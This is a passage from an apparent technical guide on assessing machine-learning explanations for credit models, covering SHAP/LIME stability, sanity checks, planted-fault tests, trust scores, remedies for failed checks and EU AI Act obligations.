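Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that later work often builds on. Let E(x) be the list of attributions for case x, and let ‖ ‖ denote ordinary distance. The analyst searches the cases x′ within a small distance of x for the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether similar cases get similar explanations by dividing the difference between two explanations by the difference between their inputs. A large ratio means that two very similar cases have very different explanations. In one test, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the heat map changed dramatically. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but for a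 neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. No single ratio is acceptable for every application, so the researchers used it only to compare methods.

An unstable explanation may still be correct. When a low earner's debt ratio rises from 0.599 to 0.600, the SHAP values fall from about 0.12 and 0.10 to 0.06 and 0.04, so the change in the explanation is about 85 times the change in the input. The explanation should change, because the predicted risk drops by almost 0.12. An assessor should therefore check whether the model's output also jumped before attributing the instability to the explanation method.

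*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, a 2021 paper, proves an upper limit on the ratio for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the input. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. A provider can therefore make the explanations more stable by adding noise, but this also blurs narrow faults. The guarantee does not cover the default-risk model, which has no steepest slope because its output jumps.

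### Stability under reseeding

SHAP software often estimates attributions from a random sample of background cases, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same output. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each test case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background cases, and compared all ten pairs of runs. One of their measures compares the three highest-ranked features in one run (A) with those in another (B):

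distance = 1 − (number of features in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

The distance is 0 if the lists contain the same features, 0.5 if one of the three differs and 1 if all three do. They also recorded how often the top feature changed. The table shows their results for a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Data set | Cases | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases whose top feature was not the same in all five runs |
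|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The two credit data sets give very different results, so a provider can't cite a published stability figure for SHAP and has to test its own model. The results also depend on the measure. A test based on the numerical distance between attributions found almost no instability because the attributions moved so little, but small movements are enough to reorder features with similar attributions.

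Confident predictions can have unstable explanations too. The neural network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top features were the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history. A lender that took its reasons for refusal from a single run could have sent this applicant either list.

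A larger background sample makes the explanations more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the top-three lists differed in 49 percent of pairs with 100 background cases and in 19 percent with 1,600. But even with 100 cases, one run over the 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

An option that takes less computation is to replace the random sample with 100 typical cases found by clustering. This made repeated runs agree much more closely, but often on the wrong top-three list. For a decision tree on the same data, Hwang and colleagues compared the results with a calculation that used all the training data as background. The top-three list differed from that reference 89 percent of the time with clustering and 6 percent of the time with random samples.

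They also retrained the models with new random seeds. On the two smaller data sets, this generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. A bank that refits its model on a small portfolio should therefore recompute the explanations, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

Five runs give only a rough idea of the variation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses 50 runs for each of 50 cases per data set. Its comparison includes a method that assigns scores at random, as a reference point for the stability scores.

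### Stability under changed settings

An analyst also has to choose how to represent the inputs. LIME can treat debt ratio as a number or sort it into bands, such as 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. If low earners' debt ratios are spread evenly, their average predicted risks in these bands are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50. The averages rise with debt, as an expert would expect, and averaging hides the dip within the middle band.

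*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies how such bands affect SHAP and LIME explanations, using a random forest with 200 trees and 12 features. It also measures how much the explanations vary when only the random seed changes. A provider needs this measurement for any test of settings, because otherwise a difference that seems to come from the bands could be noise.

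### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often apply several explanation methods to the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The interviewees cared most about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-ranked features in two explanations:

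- feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists;
- rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position;
- sign agreement requires it to have the same sign;
- signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two compare how the explanations rank a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

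For the low earner at a debt ratio of 0.60, SHAP gives debt a positive attribution, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives it a negative weight. If both explanations list debt and income, feature agreement is 1, but sign agreement is at most 0.5. Neither result is a calculation error, so the assessor learns more from finding out why they disagree than from choosing one method.

One study compared six explanation methods on four data sets. One neural network used seven features to predict whether a risk tool would rate a criminal defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features low when the other ranked them high. The version of SHAP used covered all 128 subsets of the seven features, so sampling error in SHAP can't explain its disagreements with other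 methods. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features.

Agreement was much higher in one of the image tests, where the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90. But this doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model, because LIME and SHAP both work by altering inputs and can therefore miss the same things.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how people choose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked SHAP far more often than most alternatives. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another 32 percent concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition.

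If a provider runs several explanation methods and submits the one that matches the experts' expectations, it defeats the purpose of a reasonableness check, because the match is no longer evidence about the model. The provider should name the method and its settings before seeing any results, and submit the results of every method it ran.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 percent of answers about everyday practice described personal rules of thumb or no solution at all, but only 14 people answered. Seven used rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

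### Scrambling the model

A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heat maps after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heat map that had really explained its decisions should have changed completely.

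Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals along the way. Its maps hardly changed when the network's layers were scrambled. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Simple gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map after several layers had been scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph and could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

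They then shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95 percent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes this verdict because the results depend on the test images. It used images with more than one object, for example a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

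The criticism weakens the case for rejecting a method after one failed test. But if the heat map for an image stays the same when the provider scrambles the model under assessment, the assessor still has no evidence that this map reflects anything the model learned.

The test is less useful for credit models. LIME and kernel SHAP calculate their explanations from the model's outputs, so scrambling a model will almost always change the explanations. Both methods would pass the test on the default-risk model even when their explanations fail to show the dip.

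### Planted faults

The most direct test is to put a known fault into a model and see whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 with a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it correctly classified 97 percent of images containing only sky or bamboo.

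Adebayo and colleagues found that all the explanation methods they tested put weight on the background. They compared the heat maps for 190 images with a map of the background that let some parts matter more than others. The average similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Against a stricter map that treated all parts of the background equally, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

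In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the explanation method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

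Mislabelled training data were harder to find. When 10 percent of the labels were wrong, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as it would have with the correct label. Participants did reject a model with this fault, but mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. A heat map may therefore get credit for revealing a fault that people would have found without it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

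In the bird experiment, the fault was easy to see in every image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the test more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in the training data to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag, pattern or blur to images of other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal only if this happened no more than 10 percent of the time.

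They then made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** on images with the signal, does the faulty network's explanation point to it?
- **Unknown signal:** on images without the signal, does the faulty network's explanation differ from a normal network's?
- **False alarm:** on images with the signal, does a normal network's explanation also point to it?

Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. When the tester did not know what to look for and had only images without the signal, no method reliably distinguished the faulty networks from the normal ones. Heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting signals that a normal network did not use.

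Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, rankings of influential training images, or scores for how much the model relied on a concept such as stripes. None of these explanations helped the uninformed group detect the fault. In the informed group, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible.

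The default-risk model poses the same problem, because an assessor who doesn't suspect a problem among low earners with high debt has no reason to look at the few applicants inside the dip.

Later work is less pessimistic about some methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on unknown signals, and concludes that some may be effective. But researchers in these experiments can compare a faulty model with a normal one, while an assessor usually has one model and doesn't know whether it is faulty. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed the earlier experiments in building a model with a known spurious correlation, and used that model to check its fidelity tests. A variant of integrated gradients did better in those tests than the standard version, so a provider shouldn't assume that related methods are equally good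 at finding faults.

### When explanations did expose a fault

Explanations have also helped people find real shortcuts. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

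The wolf classifier's reliance on snow was easy to catch because snow is highly visible, affected most of the predictions, and is clearly not part of a wolf. A credit model that ranked applicants by an obviously irrelevant field would be equally easy to catch. The dip in the default-risk model is much harder to spot because it affects few predictions and involves two inputs that belong in the model.

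Adebayo and colleagues also count a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues among the successes. That study clustered explanations, which does not require the analyst to guess the fault beforehand. A scatter plot of SHAP values for all applicants has the same advantage.

### Planting faults in a credit model

The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues all used images, so their detection rates do not carry over to credit models. A provider can run its own version:

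1. Alter some training records to create a fault, such as a dip for one group, and train a copy of the model on them.
2. Use response curves to confirm that the copy has learned the fault.
3. Mix explanations of the faulty copy with those of a normal one, and give them to reviewers who don't know which is which.
4. Record how often the reviewers find the fault and how often they reject the normal model.

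For example, the analyst could run this exercise on the default-risk model by moving the dip of 0.12 to different debt ratios and using SHAP to explain the predicted risk for low earners inside it. The reference would be the well-paid applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3. The check fails if debt appears to add less than 0.02 or more than 0.06 to the risk for each extra 0.1 in the debt ratio. Without a dip, the figure is always 0.04.

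| Position of the dip | Apparent effect of an extra 0.1 of debt | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.02 to 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 to just under 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.02 to 0.025 | No |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.028 to 0.03 | No |

The check works only near the reference applicant. A dip of size s lowers the debt attribution by s/2, and the analyst divides that error by the gap between the applicant's debt ratio and the reference's, so a wider gap makes the error per unit of debt smaller. In this model, the check catches a dip only within 2.5 × s of the reference debt ratio, which is 0.30 for a dip of 0.12 and 0.10 for a dip of 0.04. With a second well-paid reference applicant at a debt ratio of 0.8, the check would catch the larger dip at almost any debt ratio between 0 and 1.

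A provider who reports this result tells the assessor the size and location of the faults that the check could have missed, which a SHAP chart alone does not show. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that the provider planted, so an independent validator should choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the reviewers.

### Trust scores and certificates

Some researchers want to combine such tests into a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, average a stability score and a fidelity score with equal weight. The stability score is 1 if adding random noise to the input leaves the attributions unchanged. The fidelity score comes from a deletion test:

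fidelity(k) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x<sub>−k</sub>)| / |f(x)|

They applied the trust score to models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features each.

The paper describes a fidelity value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably changes the output, but its formula gives 1 when the output does not change at all. For LIME on a neural network, fidelity was 0.984 after the top three features were removed. The paper takes this as evidence that those features are important, although by the formula the output changed by only about 1.6 percent.

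The error changes which method scores higher. On that network, LIME's published trust score is 0.81 and SHAP's is 0.73. If fidelity is the relative change in the output, as the description implies, the same data give 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. An assessor who received only the final score could not notice this.

An empty explanation can also score well on the stability half. In some cases, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero because a boosted-tree model was almost certain of its prediction. This model's explanations had the highest stability score, 0.978. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that such explanations are uninformative and advise caution when a model is overfitted, but the score does not reflect these concerns.

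*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a "credibility index" for models used in business. The name is too broad, because the index measures only stability. With LIME on the German Credit dataset, the index ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 for four types of tree model. It can help a bank compare models.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) scores the whole system by the share of its decisions that lack an adequate explanation. It rates each explanation by how much of the prediction its top features cover, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. None of these measures tests whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. A decision also counts as explained if any one method reaches the threshold, so a provider can improve the score by adding methods.

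Pathak's case study shows that an acceptable overall score can hide poor results in one category. A fraud model that handled 50,000 transactions a day failed an audit even though only 23 percent of its decisions lacked an adequate explanation, within the limit of 25 percent. Among transactions above $10,000, the category with the highest regulatory risk, the share was 62 percent. A separate limit for that category would have revealed the problem before the auditors found it.

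Calling such a score a certificate would be misleading. Tambon and colleagues quote a definition of certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. A provider that calculates its own trust score is not a third party, and a score of 0.8 doesn't show which requirement the model meets. An independent body could certify that a provider had carried out specified tests correctly, but it would still have to justify the pass marks and guard against models built to produce misleading explanations.

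Separate results are more useful to an assessor. For the German Credit applicant with the 94 percent risk, Hwang and colleagues list each feature's median attribution, its range over five runs and how often it ranked in the top three. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs, and the number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. An assessor who sees these figures knows not to accept any single list of reasons for this applicant, and can ask for a larger background sample or a direct test of the model's outputs.

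## What happens when a check fails

A failed reasonableness check shows that the model's behaviour, or an explanation of it, conflicts with the written expectation, but it doesn't show why. The explanation or the data may be wrong, the model may have learned the wrong thing from good data, or the experts may have expected the wrong thing. A provider that guesses the cause can do damage, for example by constraining a sound model because of a faulty plot.

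### Finding the cause

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Change only the input in question and run the model | The outputs behave as expected |
| Data | Compare the training records behind the failure with their sources, correct them and retrain | Some records were wrong, and the failure disappears |
| Model | Train other, equally accurate models on the same records | Most of the other models pass |
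| Expectation | Compare the predictions with new outcomes | The outcomes agree with the model |

It makes sense to run the tests in this order, because the later ones cost more and can mislead if an earlier problem remains.

Suppose a check failed because conditional SHAP values gave postcode a share of the risk. If changing the postcode never changes the output, the model does not use it, and the attribution reflects only the postcode's link with income. A response curve consists of the model's own outputs, so it misleads in fewer ways. It can still mislead if the analyst ran the wrong model version, misread the scale or combined inputs that never occur together. Two runs of the default-risk model are enough to confirm that the low earner's predicted risk falls as the debt ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

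Next, the provider checks the training records behind the failure for errors, such as reversed outcome codes or monthly incomes in a column of yearly ones. Suppose the lender finds 17 low earners with debt ratios from 0.6 to 0.7, five of whom defaulted, and all 17 files are accurate. The default rate of 29 percent matches the model's average prediction for this group. But if the true rate were 41 percent, as the rest of the model implies, five or fewer of 17 borrowers would still default about 24 percent of the time. So there are too few records to support a dip in predicted risk for this group.

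The provider can then train other models that predict about as well as the submitted one and plot the curve that failed the check for each. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does this with partial dependence curves. It treats similar curves across the models as strong evidence that an effect reflects the phenomenon rather than one model's design. Where the curves differ, the data don't settle what the effect is. The provider should check the records first, because models trained on the same wrong records would also produce similar curves.

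*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) measures the agreement between models. It draws a band around the average curve of the set, then reports the band's width and how much of the best model's curve lies inside it. In a data set on energy efficiency, 90 percent of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside the band. The lender would have to compare the curves for low earners, because average curves hide the dip. If 18 of 20 models show a steady rise, the dip comes from the way one model fitted 17 records.

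### When the expectation is wrong

If the records are accurate and plentiful and the other models show the same pattern, the experts may be mistaken. For example, a public scheme might guarantee loans to low earners with debt ratios from 0.6 to 0.7. The dip would then be real, and removing it would make the model worse.

New repayment data can show whether the model or the experts are right, but collecting enough of it is slow. The lender approves low earners inside the dip up to a debt ratio of 0.675. On average, the model predicts that 28.5 percent of these borrowers will default, while the experts' expectation implies 40.5 percent. It takes about 170 completed loans to tell the two rates apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If debt ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lender needs about 23,000 applicants to get 170 such loans. If the experts are right, about 69 of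 the 170 borrowers will default, 20 more than the model predicts.

A provider with plenty of past data can test the expected direction without making new loans. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained credit models with constraints that force the output to move only in the expected direction, then retrained them with every direction reversed. He compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. With one widely used program, the correct constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.9 percent across five data sets, and the reversed ones lowered it by 8.6 percent. On one large consumer data set, the reductions were 0.2 and 21.2 percent, respectively.

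Koklev suggests reconsidering constraints that lower AUC about as much as reversed ones do. That happened to some extent with data on Polish companies, where the reversed constraints lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as the original ones. But this test reverses all the constraints at once and measures accuracy over the whole population. It can confirm that risk generally rises with debt, but not that low earners in one narrow band follow the pattern.

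Even good evidence against the experts may not satisfy the EU rule that the results of capital models must be "plausible and intuitive". In 2024, the Dutch central bank (DNB) and markets authority (AFM) pointed out that unintuitive results can be more accurate. They concluded in *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision* that the rules would need to be clarified, or possibly changed, before banks could use some types of AI. For now, a bank with such evidence has to show that the surprising result is plausible. The terms of a guarantee scheme, together with repayment records, would do that much better than an accuracy score.

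### Remedies and their costs

The diagnosis for the default-risk model is that the algorithm fitted a coincidence in a few accurate records. The lender can respond in several ways.

| Remedy | What the lender does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | Collects about 170 more repayment outcomes from low earners inside the dip | Long wait and losses on bad loans |
| Constrain and retrain | Forbids predicted risk to fall as debt rises | Possible loss of accuracy, full retest |
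| Narrow the range of use | Gives no score to low earners with debt ratios above 0.55 and leaves them to loan officers | Staff time for about 4.5 percent of applicants |
| Add an overlay | Adds 0.12 to the model's output inside the dip | Upkeep whenever the model changes |
| Use a simpler model | Adds one curve for debt to one for income | Loss of any real interactions |
| Withdraw the model | Returns to an older model or to manual decisions | Loss of the model's benefits for everyone |

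Correcting a wrong code in the data is easy, but filling a gap can mean waiting for loans to run their course. Data from elsewhere are available sooner but can make the model worse. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) describes a medical AI model whose performance at its original site dropped significantly after it was retrained on data from new sites. A lender that filled the gap with data on loans from another country would run a similar risk.

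The accuracy lost to a constraint depends on how many inputs it covers and how much data there is. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained versions of three boosted-tree programs. On the two largest data sets, with about 150,000 and one million loans, AUC fell by 0.2 percent or less. The largest drop was 2.9 percent, on a data set of roughly 10,500 Polish companies with constraints on 41 of 64 inputs. On that data set, the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was also about 13 percent worse. A lender that uses predicted risks to set interest rates should therefore check both measures.

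Narrowing the range of use is quick and makes the limits of the evidence clear. The excluded range should be wider than the visible dip, because 17 records are too few to show exactly where the fault ends. The scoring software also has to enforce the limit, because staff at a busy branch may still enter an excluded application if the limit is only written in the manual.

An overlay is a correction that the lender applies to the model's output. For the low earner with a debt ratio of 0.60, it raises the risk from 0.27 to 0.39. The attributions must cover the overlay too, or they will explain a score that the lender did not use. If someone later retrains the model without the dip but forgets to remove the overlay, the same applicant will get a risk of 0.51.

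Under human review, the lender keeps using the score, but a loan officer can overrule it. An officer who sees a risk of 0.27 has no reason to doubt it, so the lender has to tell officers which cases to distrust. Review and withdrawal also require people who can assess a loan without the model. DNB and AFM warn that institutions that replace expert staff with AI may lack that expertise if the model performs badly or a regulator bans it.

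### Testing the repaired model

Suppose the lender constrains and retrains the model. The results below are for an income of 18,000 euros and use the same well-paid reference applicant as before (debt ratio 0.3, risk 0.17).

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk at a debt ratio of 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted risk at a debt ratio of 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Predicted risk at a debt ratio of 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
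| Attribution of debt at 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attribution of income at 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The curve now rises by 0.04 at each step, within the expected range of 0.02 to 0.06. The attributions also pass, but they passed before the repair too, so only the curve is evidence that the repair worked.

A constraint stops predicted risk from falling as the debt ratio rises, but it allows flat stretches, and an algorithm still trained on the 17 misleading records may well produce one. If predicted risk stayed at 0.37 from a debt ratio of 0.55 to 0.70, the three risks on this grid would be 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43, and the curve would just pass even though risk did not rise between 0.59 and 0.69. The lender should therefore repeat the check on a finer grid with different starting points.

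Retraining produces a new model, and parts that nobody meant to change may be different. The lender has to test again:

- the response curves for every input and group, including those that passed before;
- accuracy, overall and by group, on data that played no part in the revision;
- the attributions, with their fidelity and stability;
- the individual decisions, with a list of applicants whose outcome changed;
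- the legal analysis, if approval rates have shifted between groups.

The last two matter even in this small example. With evenly spread debt ratios, the old model approved 45 percent of low earners and the new one approves 37.5 percent. Both approve 62.5 percent of better-paid applicants, so the gap has grown from 17.5 to 25 percentage points. If low income is correlated with a legally protected characteristic, fixing the direction of an effect has made the question of discrimination more pressing.

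*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) compares a boosted-tree model with and without monotonicity constraints, on loans from the US platform Lending Club. The constraints moved individual risk estimates towards the average, by more for some borrowers than for others, but their Shapley values changed relatively little. A summary of attributions could easily miss such shifts. The paper concludes that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. A lender with a different approval threshold would have to check this for its own applicants.

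### Legal consequences in the EU

Under the AI Act, the consequences depend on who assesses the system and whether it is already on the market. If a notified body assesses the system and its own tests do not resolve its doubts, Annex VII requires it to refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the system fails the requirement on training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data. For other failures, the annex lets the provider choose the remedy.

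The provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around. Article 45 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, requires the notified body to report every refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate to the authority responsible for that body.

A certified system can fail later, perhaps because its users have changed. Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires the notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the system by the notified body's deadline. The notified body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the provider wants to repair the model in a way that could affect compliance, it must first tell the notified body, which decides whether the change needs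 a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

A lender that assesses its own credit model must act when a check fails, even though it has no certificate that could be withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 20* applies when a provider considers, "or has reason to consider", that a high-risk system on the market does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and notify the market surveillance authorities. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

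A failed reasonableness check may trigger Article 20 if the failure affects the model's decisions. The Act has no rule that predicted risk must rise with debt, so a dip in predicted risk as debt rises is not automatically a breach. But a dip that leads to wrong approvals is relevant to the Act's accuracy requirement, and a provider with a record of the failed check would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to investigate. This creates an unfortunate incentive not to run checks, or not to record the results.

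### Guidance for banks and insurers

US banks have more discretion. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that banks generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance departs meaningfully from expectations. They also mention overlays for models that deteriorate in use. Recalibration rescales outputs to match observed outcomes. It would not help with the dip, because a rescaling that keeps applicants in the same order of risk still gives the low earner a lower predicted risk at a debt ratio of 0.60 than at 0.55.

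The agencies also accept that a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank could treat a model with an unresolved check in the same way, for example by capping the size of loans the model can approve.

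Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a more cautious option from the international association of insurance supervisors (IAIS), in which an insurer uses a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, so that a fault in the complex model never reaches a customer directly. Where an AI system isn't trustworthy enough under new or unexpected conditions, the IAIS wants the insurer to ensure that it fails safely or hands the case to a person. The credit equivalent would be software that recognises a combination of income and debt with few training records and refers the applicant to a loan officer, which would have caught the dip even if nobody knew about it.

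A firm may be unable to diagnose a failure in a purchased model, because the vendor keeps the training records. Under the strictest guideline on this point that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, issued by the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

### Waivers for models that are hard to explain

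Sometimes a model fails because nobody can explain it well enough, not because anyone has found a fault. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could let financial institutions use such a model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The waiver would cover only small gaps in explainability and would take account of how risky the use is. It would come with safeguards:

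- frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether outputs stay stable and repeatable;
- continuous monitoring of outputs;
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to stop using a high-impact model quickly once a flaw appears.

The proposal is narrower for models that calculate regulatory capital. A supervisor could allow them only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

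The case for waivers is that a ban would force banks and insurers to give up models that manage risk and serve customers better, and would give them less reason to develop such models. A lender that rejects an accurate model for lack of explanation will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid.

However, complex models may be only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones, or no more accurate at all. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a Canadian report which argues that complex models do not always predict better. They suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler challenger models under substantially different inputs.

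The safeguards can also miss faults. The default-risk model would pass a repeatability test, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. It would not trip a circuit breaker, because a risk of 0.27 is not extreme. Monitoring would reveal the dip only if the lender tracked defaults among low earners by debt ratio, and then only after about 170 loans. A waiver is therefore most defensible when the provider has already tested the outputs widely across groups and input ranges and lacks only a satisfactory explanation of them. It should not excuse a fault that a check has already confirmed.

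### How revision weakens the evidence

If a provider keeps revising a model until its plots look right, the plots become weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a check rejects 80 percent of faulty models and 5 percent of sound ones, and the assessor initially considers the model equally likely to be faulty or sound. If the provider trains one model and it passes, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 to 83 percent.

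Suppose the provider may train up to ten versions and submits the first one that passes. If the fault comes from the data, every version has it, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing anyway. At least one of the ten will then pass 89 percent of the time. A provider with sound versions will almost certainly get a pass too, so the probability that the submitted model is sound is only 53 percent, and the assessor has learned almost nothing from the check. In practice, versions of one model resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together. This makes the effect smaller, but an assessor who sees only the final plots cannot tell by how much.

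Providers have many versions to choose from without giving up accuracy. *Performance is not enough* (2023) presents a linear model, a decision tree, a neural network and a random forest that predict equally well on the same test data but have clearly different partial dependence curves. Its data were artificial and built to produce this result, but feature rankings can also differ between similarly accurate models on real data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one case, a feature ranks first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, at nearly identical accuracy. A provider whose experts expect that feature to matter can submit the model that ranks it first.

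A formal proof that predicted risk never falls as debt rises is as good for the tenth version of a model as for the first, because it covers every input. The problem is using a few good-looking curves to support a claim about behavior that nobody checked. For example, if a model is constrained so that predicted risk cannot fall as debt rises, its debt curve will always pass the direction check, but that is no evidence that the model treats income or employment sensibly.

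### Reusing test data

The same effect occurs in accuracy tests. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends using a test set only once, and testing on additional unseen data after any retuning. A model that improves over several rounds on the same test set may have improved only on that set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) adds that this can happen without any intent to cheat, because the developer learns something about the test data from every result.

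*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how much test data is needed. Let T be the number of versions, ε the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it for any version. If the developer fixes all the versions before seeing any test result, one test set of this size is enough:

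n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

If each version depends on the previous result, the simple solution is to use a fresh test set for each one, which multiplies the number of cases needed by the number of versions, T. With ten versions and a 5 percent chance of an error above 2 percentage points, the requirement rises from about 7,500 cases to 75,000. Few lenders have that many completed loans to spare, and hospitals cannot collect that many cases of a rare disease.

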